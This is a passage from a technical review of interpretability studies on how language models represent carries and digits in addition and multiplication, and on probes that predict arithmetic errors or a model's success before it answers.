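The probe for carry potential is a regression, and the others are logistic regressions. The model's digit comes first, as expected at the last layer.

A map of the hidden states helps explain the rest of the order. Wen and colleagues used UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions while keeping nearby points together as far as possible. The states formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each cluster split into strands by carry, so a 3 reached without a carry lay apart from a 3 reached with a carry of 1. Columns with the same sum before the carry formed a path from one cluster to the next. For example, a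 column adding up to 1 passes through the clusters for 1, 2 and 3 as the carry goes from 0 to 2. Most errors lay on the sparse stretches between clusters.

Flattened maps can show patterns that are not in the data, so Wen and colleagues also measured distances in the original 2,560 dimensions. The states again followed the order of carry potential along each path, except for raw sums ending in 8 or 9. Those paths would have to cross from 9 to 0, which lie far apart in Qwen3-4B. The clusters therefore form an open line, unlike the closed circles that Levy and Geva found with probes in Llama 3 and Mistral.

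On such a map, an off-by-one error moves a state along its path, which leaves the raw sum unchanged and easy to decode. Correctness is hard to decode because errors lie on both sides of every border between neighbouring digits, as do many right answers. A binary logistic regression divides the space with one flat boundary, so it is poorly suited to errors scattered over about nine borders. This may be why correctness was much easier to predict in Gemma's three-digit sums, where the best detectors were small neural networks or pairs of probes.

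If the noise model is right, even the best possible detector would make some mistakes. Suppose the hidden state contains only the noisy potential, with a noise level of 0.05, and half the digits in the data are wrong. The best strategy is then to flag every digit whose noisy potential is within about 0.09 of a whole number. This would catch 96 per cent of the errors but also flag 14 per cent of the correct digits, for an accuracy of about 91 per cent.

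A truth probe could reach the same 91 per cent without any record of the true carry, by reading the model's digit and replacing it, in every flagged case, with the neighbouring digit on the other side of the border. The same objection arose with balanced data for three-digit sums, but it is stronger here because the noise model itself predicts many borderline cases.

How much of the 94.85 per cent this could explain depends on what share of the digits were wrong. That share is unclear because Wen and colleagues describe the data in one place as a single balanced set and in another as separate sets, each balanced for its own target. If half of the digits were wrong, the truth probe must have been right on at least 90 per cent of the errors. If only 14 per cent were wrong, as in the later test set, the minimum is about 63 per cent.

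The noise model also fits poorly with the conclusion Wen and colleagues draw from it, that the language model often represents the correct potential and fails only when it selects a token. Their equations add the noise before the rounding, so the represented potential is already wrong, and the equations include no correct copy.

Probes at every layer of Qwen3-4B found no sign of a correct digit that the model later discards. They found almost nothing about the current digit up to layer 23. At layer 24, the raw sum, the true digit and the model's digit became readable together, and the estimate of the carry potential improved sharply. The carry's readability fluctuated more across layers, and it rose in clearer steps in the output of the attention blocks than in that of the feed-forward blocks. The model's own readout, applied to the intermediate states, did not produce the digit until about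 layer 30, some six layers after trained probes could read it.

### Moving the carry by steering

Wen and colleagues tested whether the model uses the carry potential by changing its hidden state. In columns with a raw sum ending in 3, they averaged the hidden states for correct answers in which the model wrote 4 after a carry of 1 and, separately, for those in which it wrote 5 after a carry of 2. They scaled the difference between the averages to length 1, added a multiple *α* of this direction to the last-layer state of other sums, and recorded when the preferred digit changed.

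| Case | Potential | Change in digit | *α* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 5 | 2.36 | 5 to 4 | about −0.5 |
| False carry, wrote 5 for 4 | 1.96 | 5 to 4 | about −0.1 |
| Missed carry, wrote 4 for 5 | 2.00 | 4 to 5 | about 0.3 |
| Right answer, 4 | 1.62 | 4 to 5 | about 0.5 |

The two errors needed a smaller push than the two right answers, as expected if errors lie near the border, but with only four examples this ordering is suggestive at best. The intervention also comes at the end of the network and pushes along a line from states producing 4 to states producing 5, so it would favour 5 over 4 whether or not the model had represented a carry. To show that the carry potential takes part in the calculation, one would have to change it in an earlier layer, around layer 24, and see the later layers produce a different digit as a result.

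### Raw sum or carry

To check that the raw sum usually remains intact when the model answers wrongly, Wen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the full sum, from 0 to 27. On data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the network's predictions were correct 89 per cent of the time. Even if it made no errors on the right answers, it must have recovered the raw sum for at least 79 per cent of the wrong ones. The network's errors were scattered across the map rather than following a single path, so a minority of the model's mistakes probably begin in the column itself.

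A second test comes from the method that Wen and colleagues built to correct the model's digits. One probe decodes the raw sum, another decodes the carry potential and rounds it down, and the two results together give a digit. Replacing one decoded value at a time with the true one shows which of them causes more trouble. The figures are in per cent:

| Raw sum | Carry | Digits right | Wrong digits fixed | Right digits kept |
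|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded | Decoded | 86.7 | 42.3 | 93.9 |
| Decoded | True | 96.0 | 69.3 | 99.0 |
| True | Decoded | 90.5 | 65.4 | 94.6 |

Supplying the true carry raises accuracy by 9.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the true raw sum. Wen and colleagues conclude that the noisy carry potential is the main bottleneck and that the column sum is robust even when the written digit is wrong.

The column for wrong digits supports only the first half of that conclusion. When the true carry is supplied, the result is right exactly when the decoded raw sum is right, so the raw-sum probe was right on about 69 per cent of the digits that the model got wrong. By the same reasoning, the carry probe was right on about 65 per cent of them, so the two were almost equally unreliable on the model's errors. The carry affects overall accuracy more mainly because of the digits that the model got right,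 where the carry probe failed in about 5 per cent of cases and the raw-sum probe in 1 per cent.

The probe may also cause part of the carry's unreliability. A regression that estimates the potential and rounds it down will make mistakes near whole numbers even if the model makes none. In the earlier comparison, this type of probe recovered the carry 92 per cent of the time, while a classifier trained on the carry itself recovered it 97 per cent of the time. Repeating the test with the classifier would give a fairer measure of how well the model represents the carry.

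The evidence that carries are the main cause therefore comes more from the errors themselves. Nearly all of them are off by one, and they cluster where the potential is close to a whole number. There is no reason to expect misread columns to produce either pattern.

### Close carries in larger models

The same pattern appears in models whose hidden states outsiders cannot see. Bie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution, and Gemma 3 27B. They gave each model 100 sums of two random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer.

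To find the borderline carry errors described earlier, which they call close carry errors, the researchers compared each answer with the true sum from left to right and classified only the first wrong digit. A case is borderline when a column adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into that column. For example, it would be a close carry error if the answer to 11 + 19 began with 2 instead of 3.

In terms of carry potential, a close carry is a digit whose potential lies within about 0.1 of 1, because a next column that totals 9 puts the potential between 0.9 and 1, and one that totals 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1. Roughly one column in five qualifies. Across all models, 9,347 answers contained a close carry error and no misalignment, 8,081 were misaligned only, and 543 met both definitions. Gemma 3 27B had the smallest share of errors explained by the two types together, at 56 per cent.

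If a model fails at each close carry independently with probability *p*, it handles all *n* correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding two random numbers of about 75 digits typically involves 15 close carries, so a 2 per cent failure rate at each leaves a 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74 per cent chance of a correct answer.

Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They set *p* for each model to match its overall error rate, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If the failures are independent, the share of first mistakes should shrink slightly, by a fixed ratio, from each close carry to the next. The counts were often close to this prediction, and Gemma 3 27B matched it best. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the final digits.

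The noise model would predict independent failures if each digit brought a fresh random error. However, the 2 per cent risk in the example corresponds to a noise level of about 0.005, much lower than in Qwen3-4B. At a noise level of 0.05, the average risk at a close carry is about 20 per cent, and a model would get 15 such carries right only 4 per cent of the time.

Other evidence suggests that accuracy depends on more than distance from a whole number. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares additions with different carry patterns in three checkpoints from different stages of a model's post-training. Accuracy was highest (97 to 100 per cent) when a carry ran through every digit, and lowest (66 to 74 per cent) when the digits resembled a long chain of carries but did not form one.

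Noise centred on zero should produce false carries and missed carries about equally often, so this imbalance points to a bias. A model may have learned that certain digit patterns usually bring a carry, and may apply that rule too often. The long chains were also less varied than the other sums, which may have made them easier to recognise.

By late 2026 the strongest models made such errors only in far longer sums. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 217 of 220 problems, consisting of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. Its three errors came in sums of 300 and 1,000 digits. Adding two random 300-digit numbers produces about 60 close carries, and a 2 per cent risk of error at each would leave a 30 per cent chance of a correct answer. The model must either have a far lower risk per carry or avoid the problem by working through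 the sum in writing. Its wrong answers were complete and had the same form as its right ones, so their appearance would not have revealed the errors.

### When the answer is barely readable

In Qwen3-4B, the true digit is usually decodable even when the model writes a neighbouring one. A small fine-tuned model gives a contrasting picture. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on additions with operands of up to 15 digits. They then trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer, using 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, to decode the last digit of each operand and of the sum. They repeated this with a second version of the model, which received extra numerical features and extra training targets such as the carries and the length of the answer. The accuracies are in per cent, and guessing would score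 10:

| Last digit of | Ordinary fine-tuning | With numerical training |
|---|---|---|
| First operand | 87.0 | 99.6 |
| Second operand | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| Sum | 12.7 | 84.8 |

In the ordinary version, the operands were present, but the last digit of their sum was almost unreadable. Even readings of whether the sum was odd or even were correct only 62.5 per cent of the time.

This model got 94.4 per cent of additions right within its training range, so it must produce the last digit at some point. Llama 3.2 writes up to three digits per token, starting from the left. About half of the pairs in the probe data add up to 1,000 or more, and for those the last digit belongs to a second token, which the model does not have to produce yet. For the other half, the model has to produce the whole answer in the next step, so the digit must be available to the readout even though Barman and colleagues'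 probe could not find it. The probe looked for regular circular patterns in the hidden state, and the model may store the sum in some other form.

The version with numerical training shows that a readable digit does not guarantee correct long sums. Its accuracy was 97.7 per cent within the training range, 26.7 per cent when the operands had one or two more digits than any in training, and 0.1 per cent when they had three or four more. The ordinary version's accuracy in the two longer ranges was 0.1 per cent and zero. The probes covered only operands of up to three digits, so it is unknown whether the last digit was still readable in the sums that failed.

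Asking a model to write down its carries is also unreliable. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a step-by-step rule for addition and told it to record the remaining digits, the carry and the partial answer after every step. Over 1,000 sums, the new carry it recorded was right only 49.4 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same value. It still got 594 of the sums right, but its answer agreed with its last recorded step in only 28 of those. For 55900 + 40560, it filled the partial answer with zeros and its last recorded step would have given 100000, but it correctly answered 96460.

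## Multiplication and division

Sun and colleagues left open whether their detectors would also work for multiplication and division. A similar signal is plausible because models seem to use one representation of numbers for all four operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, a shape that combines circles with a straight line. The helix had a strong causal role in addition and subtraction and some role in multiplication and integer division.

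### Sine-wave probes

The most direct evidence on harder operations comes from Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, the first version of the study whose number probes carried over from ordinary text to mathematical expressions. Kadlčík and colleagues had designed the probe for the vectors that number tokens receive before the first layer. It gives every whole number *i* from 0 to 999 a score as a possible reading of a hidden state *x*:

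score(*i*) = (*W*₂*s*ᵢ) · (*W*₁*x*)

Here *s*ᵢ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of *i* at many frequencies. The learned matrix *W*₁ compresses the hidden state into a short vector, and *W*₂ converts each list into a vector of the same length. The probe outputs the number with the highest score.

A wave that repeats every 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it indicates the last digit, while a slower wave distinguishes the three numbers. The probe uses the same waves for all numbers, so it can identify numbers that were not in its training data. Logistic regression cannot, because it learns a separate weight vector for each number.

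Štefánik and colleagues used these probes to look for the true result inside Llama 3.2 3B and found it much more easily when the model answered correctly. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because on a correct answer a probe can succeed by reading the model's output. Across all four operations, the decoded value moved closer to the true result from layer to layer. But in the final hidden states of the 1-billion-parameter Llama, probes recovered nearly all sums and only about half of the products. The researchers suspect that products depart from the sine-wave pattern there.

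### Right results behind wrong answers

Štefánik and colleagues then counted how often the probe at any layer returned the true result. The figures are in per cent, and the last row is 100 minus the failure rate they give:

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 100 | 99.8 | 90.4 | 5.9 |
| Wrong answers with the true result at some layer | – | 56.8 | 26.3 | 94.4 |
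| Right answers with the true result at some layer | 98.6 | 99.97 | 73.9 | 94.1 |

These figures are almost certainly for Llama 3.2 3B. The original caption does not include a model name, but the multiplication accuracy matches the 90.38 per cent that the researchers report for that model in another test.

These results do not show that the model had worked out the answer and then lost it. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, and an answer counts if the probe at any one of them finds the true result. If each layer's probe had a 1 per cent chance of hitting the true result by accident, independently of the others, 25 per cent of answers would count. With a 10 per cent chance, 95 per cent would. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller, but its size is unknown. A useful control would count how often at least one layer's probe returns a particular wrong number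 of similar size.

The division result is the least informative. The probe found the true quotient at some layer for 94.4 per cent of wrong answers and 94.1 per cent of right ones, so finding it does not indicate whether the model will answer correctly. Quotients can also be easy to guess. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) notes that half of its integer-division problems, with operands up to 300, had the answer 0. If the problems here were similar, a probe that often returned small numbers would frequently be right.

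The model's 5.9 per cent accuracy in division probably understates its ability. Štefánik and colleagues identified the layers that most often turned a correct reading into an incorrect one, and removed them one at a time. Removing layer 5, 9 or 11 cut division errors by 27 to 64 per cent, which implies an accuracy of roughly 31 to 66 per cent. Removing a layer is unlikely to create an ability to divide, so the intact model probably had more of that ability than it showed, and some of its failures may have come from the way it responded to the prompt. In multiplication, only one of the three removals helped, raising accuracy from 90.38 to 92.91 per cent.

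For subtraction, the 56.8 per cent comes from a model that makes about two errors per thousand problems. Multiplication offers the clearest comparison. In nearly three-quarters of the multiplication errors, the probe found the true result in no layer. It also missed the result in about a quarter of the correct answers, so some of the misses are due to the probe's limits.

### Steering towards the known answer

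The 2026 version of the study includes a steering test in which, according to Bolton and colleagues, the researchers pushed the model's output representations closer to the sine-wave pattern, using the known right answer as the target.

This tests the model's representation. If moving a state along the sine-wave pattern changes the output as intended, the model makes some use of that pattern. The test is not a useful way to correct errors, because it requires already knowing the right answer.

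Models seem to differ in how much they rely on the wave pattern. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Google's Gemma 4 12B. Steering along sine-wave directions made the intended number the top prediction in 52 per cent of trials with Llama, but in only about 5 per cent with Gemma. Wave patterns were visible in both models, so their presence in a hidden state does not guarantee that the model relies on them.

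### Why carries are larger in products

The operands themselves seem to explain few multiplication errors. The adjustment of four badly decoded number vectors that Kadlčík and colleagues tried on addition cut the error rate on multiplications involving those numbers only from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent, a smaller improvement. Carries are a more obvious suspect, because they can be much larger than in a sum. Bolton and colleagues illustrate this with 99 × 99 = 9801. In the table below, the raw sum of a column is the sum of the digit products that belong to it:

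| Column | Digit products | Raw sum | Carry coming in | Total | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 × 9 | 81 | 0 | 81 | 1 |
| Tens | 9 × 9, 9 × 9 | 162 | 8 | 170 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 × 9 | 81 | 17 | 98 | 8 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The hundreds column receives a carry of 17, whereas adding three numbers never produces a carry above 2. Longer factors add more digit products to each column, and the resulting carries can affect several columns at once. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites earlier work in which this long-range carrying was the last part of multiplication that small transformers learned.

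Bolton and colleagues gave five small language models 16,991 multiplication problems to test whether the noise model of addition errors also applies to multiplication. The problems included every pair of factors of at most two digits each, and random samples of larger problems up to three digits by four. Each prompt was a bare expression such as "47 × 83 =".

When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, the formula fit best with a noise level of 0.13, but R² was −1.74, so the formula's squared errors were 2.74 times those of a flat line at the average error rate. The model's multiplication errors did not cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number.

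Bolton and colleagues suggest that errors in the digit products and errors in adding them up are too mixed together to leave a clear pattern. The poor fit may also come from their use of one noise level for all carries, from 0 to 17, although Wen and colleagues had found that noise grows as more numbers enter a sum. If the noise were about 5 per cent of the carry, it would be 0.05 for a carry of 1 but 0.85 for a carry of 17, enough to wipe out any peaks near whole numbers. The poor fit therefore rules out only this version of the noise model, and carries may still be a cause of errors.

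Accuracy fell as the number of columns producing a carry rose. For example, 40 × 22 has no such columns and 99 × 55 has three. The pattern held for every problem size except three digits by four, where too few problems had no carries. But problems without carries also have small digits, and therefore easier digit products, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the carry.

### Wrong digits with the right parity

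Although the fit failed, the wrong digits followed a pattern. In the tens column, Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong digits, and 92.7 per cent of them had the same parity as the true digit (both odd or both even), such as a 4 or 8 in place of a 6. Random errors would preserve parity 44.4 per cent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the true one.

The rate for the units column was similar, at 89.8 per cent, but less surprising. A product is odd only if both factors are odd, so three-quarters of units digits are even, and the model wrote mostly even digits there. Accounting for this raises the chance rate to 79.1 per cent. The tens digits of the products had no such imbalance.

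The five models compare as follows, from the most to the least accurate:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with right parity (per cent) | Products right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2 | 25.0 |

Llama and Gemma showed no effect. Tokenization alone does not explain this, because Gemma also uses one token per digit, and inserting spaces to make Llama do the same did not produce the effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the two models may have been too inaccurate for it to appear. But the effect held in Qwen3.5-2B on hard problems. The model got only 26.5 per cent of three-digit by three-digit products right, yet 91 per cent of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity. The effect does not track accuracy within the Qwen family either, since the smallest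 model scored highest but preserved parity much less often than Qwen3.5-2B.

The parity result rules out carries that are one too high or too low as the cause of most wrong tens digits, because such a carry always changes the digit's parity. At most 7.3 per cent of the wrong tens digits can be off by one, compared with 93 per cent of the errors that Wen and colleagues analysed in Qwen3-4B's long sums. A carry that is wrong by two would preserve parity, but it is unclear why carries would be wrong by two and so rarely by one.

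A simpler explanation is that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even separately from its remainder when divided by 5. Together, these two facts determine the digit. A wave that repeats every two numbers could preserve parity while information about the remainder degrades. This would fit the wave-like representations found in other models, but Bolton and colleagues studied only written answers and left the search for such a signal in the hidden states to future work.

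In the highest columns, by contrast, most wrong digits were off by one: 64 per cent in the ten-thousands column and 85 per cent in the hundred-thousands. Bolton and colleagues attribute these errors to noise in accumulated carries, although a slightly wrong estimate of the product's overall size would have the same effect. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers missed the true product by only 1.1 per cent on average. For a product near 250,000, that is an error of 2,750, which would change the ten-thousands digit by one in about 28 per cent of cases and never by two. Only the largest problems have digits in these columns, so the percentages are based on fewer errors than the parity result.

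### From rough size to exact product

The hidden states of Gemma 4 12B also contain an early estimate of the answer's size. Juan and colleagues had the model multiply numbers up to 99 by a single digit. In 47 × 8, for instance, 7 × 8 = 56, so the last digit is 6 and the carry is 5. Then 4 × 8 + 5 = 37, so the answer is 376.

The researchers trained one probe to identify the exact product and another to read slow waves that span the whole range of products and so indicate approximate size. The slow-wave probe was already informative in layers where the exact probe usually failed. In those layers, the true product was often among the exact probe's top candidates but not ranked first. The exact probe became much more accurate around layer 35. The model seems to narrow the product to a rough range before determining its exact value.

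Juan and colleagues also looked for the parts of the hidden state that control each step. For each quantity, they learned a small set of directions and swapped the state's components along those directions between two problems. The units product, 56 in the example, had its strongest influence around layer 36. The tens total, 37, had a weaker influence that lasted through the later layers.

A stricter test used pairs of problems whose answers shared their last two digits but had different tens totals, such as 42 × 8 = 336 and 59 × 4 = 236. In the late layers, the swap almost always transferred the internal tens total but transferred the complete answer much less often. No single set of directions controlled the result as fully as in addition and subtraction. The directions also changed with depth, and those that carried the units product at layer 36 gradually became less aligned with the ones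 that mattered in later layers.

These experiments used only problems that the model answered correctly. They suggest that a model could get a product wrong by finding its approximate size but not its exact value. The small relative errors of Qwen3.5-2B would be consistent with this. Testing it would require running the same probes on wrong products and checking whether exact decoding fails to improve around layer 35.

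### What a detector would have to read

The column total, which is the sum of the column's digit products plus the incoming carry, is the most useful quantity for a detector that works column by column. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) uses it as a probe target because it contains everything needed from the columns to the right. Its last digit is the answer digit and the rest is the next carry, so a total of 170 gives the digit 0 and a carry of 17. Computing the total requires every digit product in that column and in the columns to its right, so a detector at the first digit of the answer would depend on the whole multiplication.

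The column total in multiplication takes many more values than the quantities that Wen and colleagues decoded in addition. It can reach 170 for two-digit factors, whereas the raw sum of three digits in addition is at most 27. A logistic probe would need examples of every value, so a sine-wave probe seems better suited, because it can generalise to totals absent from its training data. The sine-wave probe would probably have to be trained separately for each layer, given how much the directions in Gemma shift between layers.

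The probes of Štefánik and colleagues are not accurate enough for the simpler method of reading the complete product and comparing it with the model's answer. In 26.1 per cent of correct multiplications, no layer's probe returned the true product, so a detector that used any one of these probes would raise a false alarm on at least that share of correct answers. Because the model is right 90.4 per cent of the time, that is about 24 false alarms per 100 problems. The same 100 problems would contain fewer than 10 real errors, so at least 71 per cent of the warnings would be false.

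A check on parity alone would also be of little use, since it would miss 92.7 per cent of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits. The detector would need the digit's remainder when divided by 5, which this model may have lost. In that case no probe could recover the right digit, but one might still detect that the hidden state does not clearly favour any one of 4, 6 or 8, and so warn of an error.

When to check for errors is another open problem, because leading and lower digits seem to fail in different ways. For two-digit sums and differences, Juan and colleagues found that Gemma 4 12B already stores the second digit while writing the first, in directions that the readout ignores. When they swapped that stored information, the next digit changed as intended in 77.6 per cent of cases. If products work similarly, a detector could check the lower digits before the model writes them, but the experiment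 did not include multiplication.

Errors may be easier to detect when the model writes out long multiplication step by step. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) studied training models to correct such calculations, using artificial mistakes based on the errors small models made in four-digit problems. One type was the close carry error already seen in long sums, placed in an addition step. Existing addition detectors could be tried on the addition steps, but the partial products, such as 4,821 × 7, would need a detector trained on multiplication errors.

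## Prediction before the model starts to answer

A warning saves the most work if it comes before the model writes anything. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer correctly. Later studies leave the model unchanged and train a probe on its hidden states at the end of the question.

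### A direction learned from trivia

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions. Each prompt contained three worked examples and the question, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers stored the hidden state at the prompt's last token, then let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong.

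Their probe is a single direction, found by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones:

*w* = *μ*(right) − *μ*(wrong), score(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*) · *w* / |*w*|

Here *x* is a new hidden state and *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score predicts a right answer. They chose one layer per model using trivia questions only, then applied the direction to other subjects. Two of these involve arithmetic: 6,000 bare questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the GSM8K word problems. The AUROCs were:

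| Model | Trivia | Bare arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The direction transferred poorly to the word problems, as the paper concludes for mathematical reasoning in general, but on bare arithmetic it did better than on trivia itself in five of the six models.

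Poor transfer only partly explains the failure on GSM8K. Even a direction trained on GSM8K itself classified only 65 to 67 per cent of answers correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for the trivia direction. These figures must give right and wrong answers equal weight, because the models solved only 11 to 44 per cent of the problems, and always predicting failure would score at least 56 per cent on plain accuracy. The models solved so few problems because the prompt asked for the final number immediately, with no written steps.

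The good scores on bare arithmetic are less impressive than they look because the questions vary so much in difficulty. The prompt's worked examples include 927 + 855 and 531 × 955. Suppose a third of the questions are multiplications, and a model gets every addition and subtraction right but only 40 per cent of the products. A detector that simply flagged every multiplication would have an AUROC of 0.92, higher than any in the table. The same problem affects the arithmetic result from Kadavath and colleagues. Their estimator reached 0.928 after training only on trivia, but the test mixed 19 kinds of question, from 4 + 9 to 622 × 363 − 596. On GSM8K, the estimator reached 0.624.

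The depth of the signal also suggests that the direction tracks the difficulty of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, though layer 12 would have been better for bare arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.901. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, the operands reach the last token only around layers 15 to 17. If the same is true in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe predicts success before the last token has the numbers needed to compute the answer. This argument does not cover models such as Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, where the best layer for arithmetic came later.

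One baseline was a classifier also trained on trivia but given only an embedding of the question's text. It scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on bare arithmetic, so the hidden states carried information that transferred better, though a text classifier trained on arithmetic might have done much better. The other baseline, asking each model how confident it was, mostly worked badly, but Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 on bare arithmetic, well above the probe's 0.835.

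### Probes trained on mathematics

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes directly on mathematical problems and let the models write out their solutions. They sampled five solutions per problem and counted the model as successful if the most common answer was right. The probes read the hidden state at one of the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. The researchers chose the token and layer using validation data, then tested once.

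The table gives the test AUROC, with the chosen layer in brackets. MATH and AMC contain problems from school competitions, and AIME contains problems from a harder competition. The last three rows show results for one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, set to reason at different lengths.

| Model | MATH | AMC | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 (21) | 0.848 (22) | 0.767 (20) | 0.679 (28) |
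| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.739 (27) | – | 0.640 (23) | 0.701 (13) |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 0.845 (17) | 0.793 (12) | 0.761 (17) | 0.778 (24) |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 0.850 (15) | 0.735 (13) | 0.629 (16) | 0.568 (19) |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 0.860 (15) | 0.691 (16) | 0.686 (17) | 0.286 (10) |

The AIME column is weak evidence because the test set has only 30 problems, and gpt-oss-20b at the high setting failed just two of them. AUROC then compares only 56 pairs of one failure and one success, so moving a single failure from one end of the ranking to the other changes the score by 0.5. Having so few failures or successes can also make scores misleadingly high. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 1.000 on AIME for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had solved one problem out of 30.

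One of the paper's main claims is that success becomes harder to predict as the model reasons for longer. The average AUROC for gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one, but most of that drop comes from AIME, and there was no drop on MATH. The AMC results are better evidence for the claim, with AUROC falling by 0.10 on 2,975 test problems. A decline is plausible because longer reasoning leaves more to be settled after the model has read the question.

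The probes pick up more than the length of the question. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for a predictor that used only the number of words and 0.76 for one that used the frequencies of particular words. On GSM8K, both baselines had AUROCs below 0.6.

A stronger text-based predictor might do as well as a probe on hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches slightly later, 48 tokens into the model's reasoning. Where the model had not yet stated an answer, a probe on its hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a word-frequency classifier given the text up to that point. A fine-tuned language model did better than the word-frequency classifier, and the paper concludes that hidden states do not beat every text-based predictor at ranking different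 questions.

### Human difficulty and the model's own

The AMC problems also have difficulty scores based on students' results, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could compare what is hard for people with what is hard for the model. Linear probes predicted the human scores with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. At every reasoning setting, the probes trained on success rate still predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures better than the human scores did, so they must capture some difficulty specific to the model.

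Kadavath and colleagues tested how much of the signal is specific to one model by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, trained on different data, on trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model gave a higher probability of success to the questions that it alone got right, but the difference was only 5.5 percentage points for one model and 6.8 for the other. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with arithmetic problems.

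### Routing questions to models

A system can use an estimate of success to choose which model receives a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options (the three gpt-oss-20b settings and two 7-billion-parameter models). They sent each question to the option with the highest value of *p* − *λc*, where *p* is the predicted probability of success, *c* is the option's normalised cost and *λ* is the weight given to cost.

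On MATH, this routing matched the 92 per cent accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at the high setting for about 70 per cent less money. But the high setting cost $40.00, and the medium setting was nearly as accurate, getting 91.4 per cent right for $11.78. The router got 91.7 per cent right for $10.35, which is 12 per cent less than the medium setting cost. On GSM8K, routing saved nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone got 94.5 per cent right for $0.43, and the router cost $0.47 to do as well. Perfect predictions would have given 95.7 per cent on MATH for $6.37, so the probes captured only part of the possible gain.

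### When the answer first appears

Such a probe can be reading the model's answer only if the model has worked one out by the end of the question. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested whether this happens in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the models wrote out each step, first finding B = 5 and then A = 6. All values were single digits.

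The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No expression such as 2 + 3 occurred in both sets, so the probes could not rely on memorised results. For each variable, the researchers compared the best probe accuracy anywhere in the question with the best anywhere in the written steps.

Probes on Qwen2.5-7B decoded the final answer with 17.9 per cent accuracy while the model read the question and 100 per cent while it wrote out the steps. Six of the other models scored between 17.8 and 18.6 per cent during reading. Five of them scored exactly 17.8, as would happen if the probes always guessed the most common digit. During reading, the probes could partly decode the intermediate value B, which takes a single addition, with 29 to 67 per cent accuracy depending on the model. In problems with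 three steps, the values became decodable one after another, each a few tokens before the model wrote it.

Kudo and colleagues supported this timing with an intervention that replaced some of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states with states from a different problem. Replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on the value of B that the model later wrote, but replacing those at the same equation in the written steps changed it. In other model families, the written value depended weakly on the hidden states in the question.

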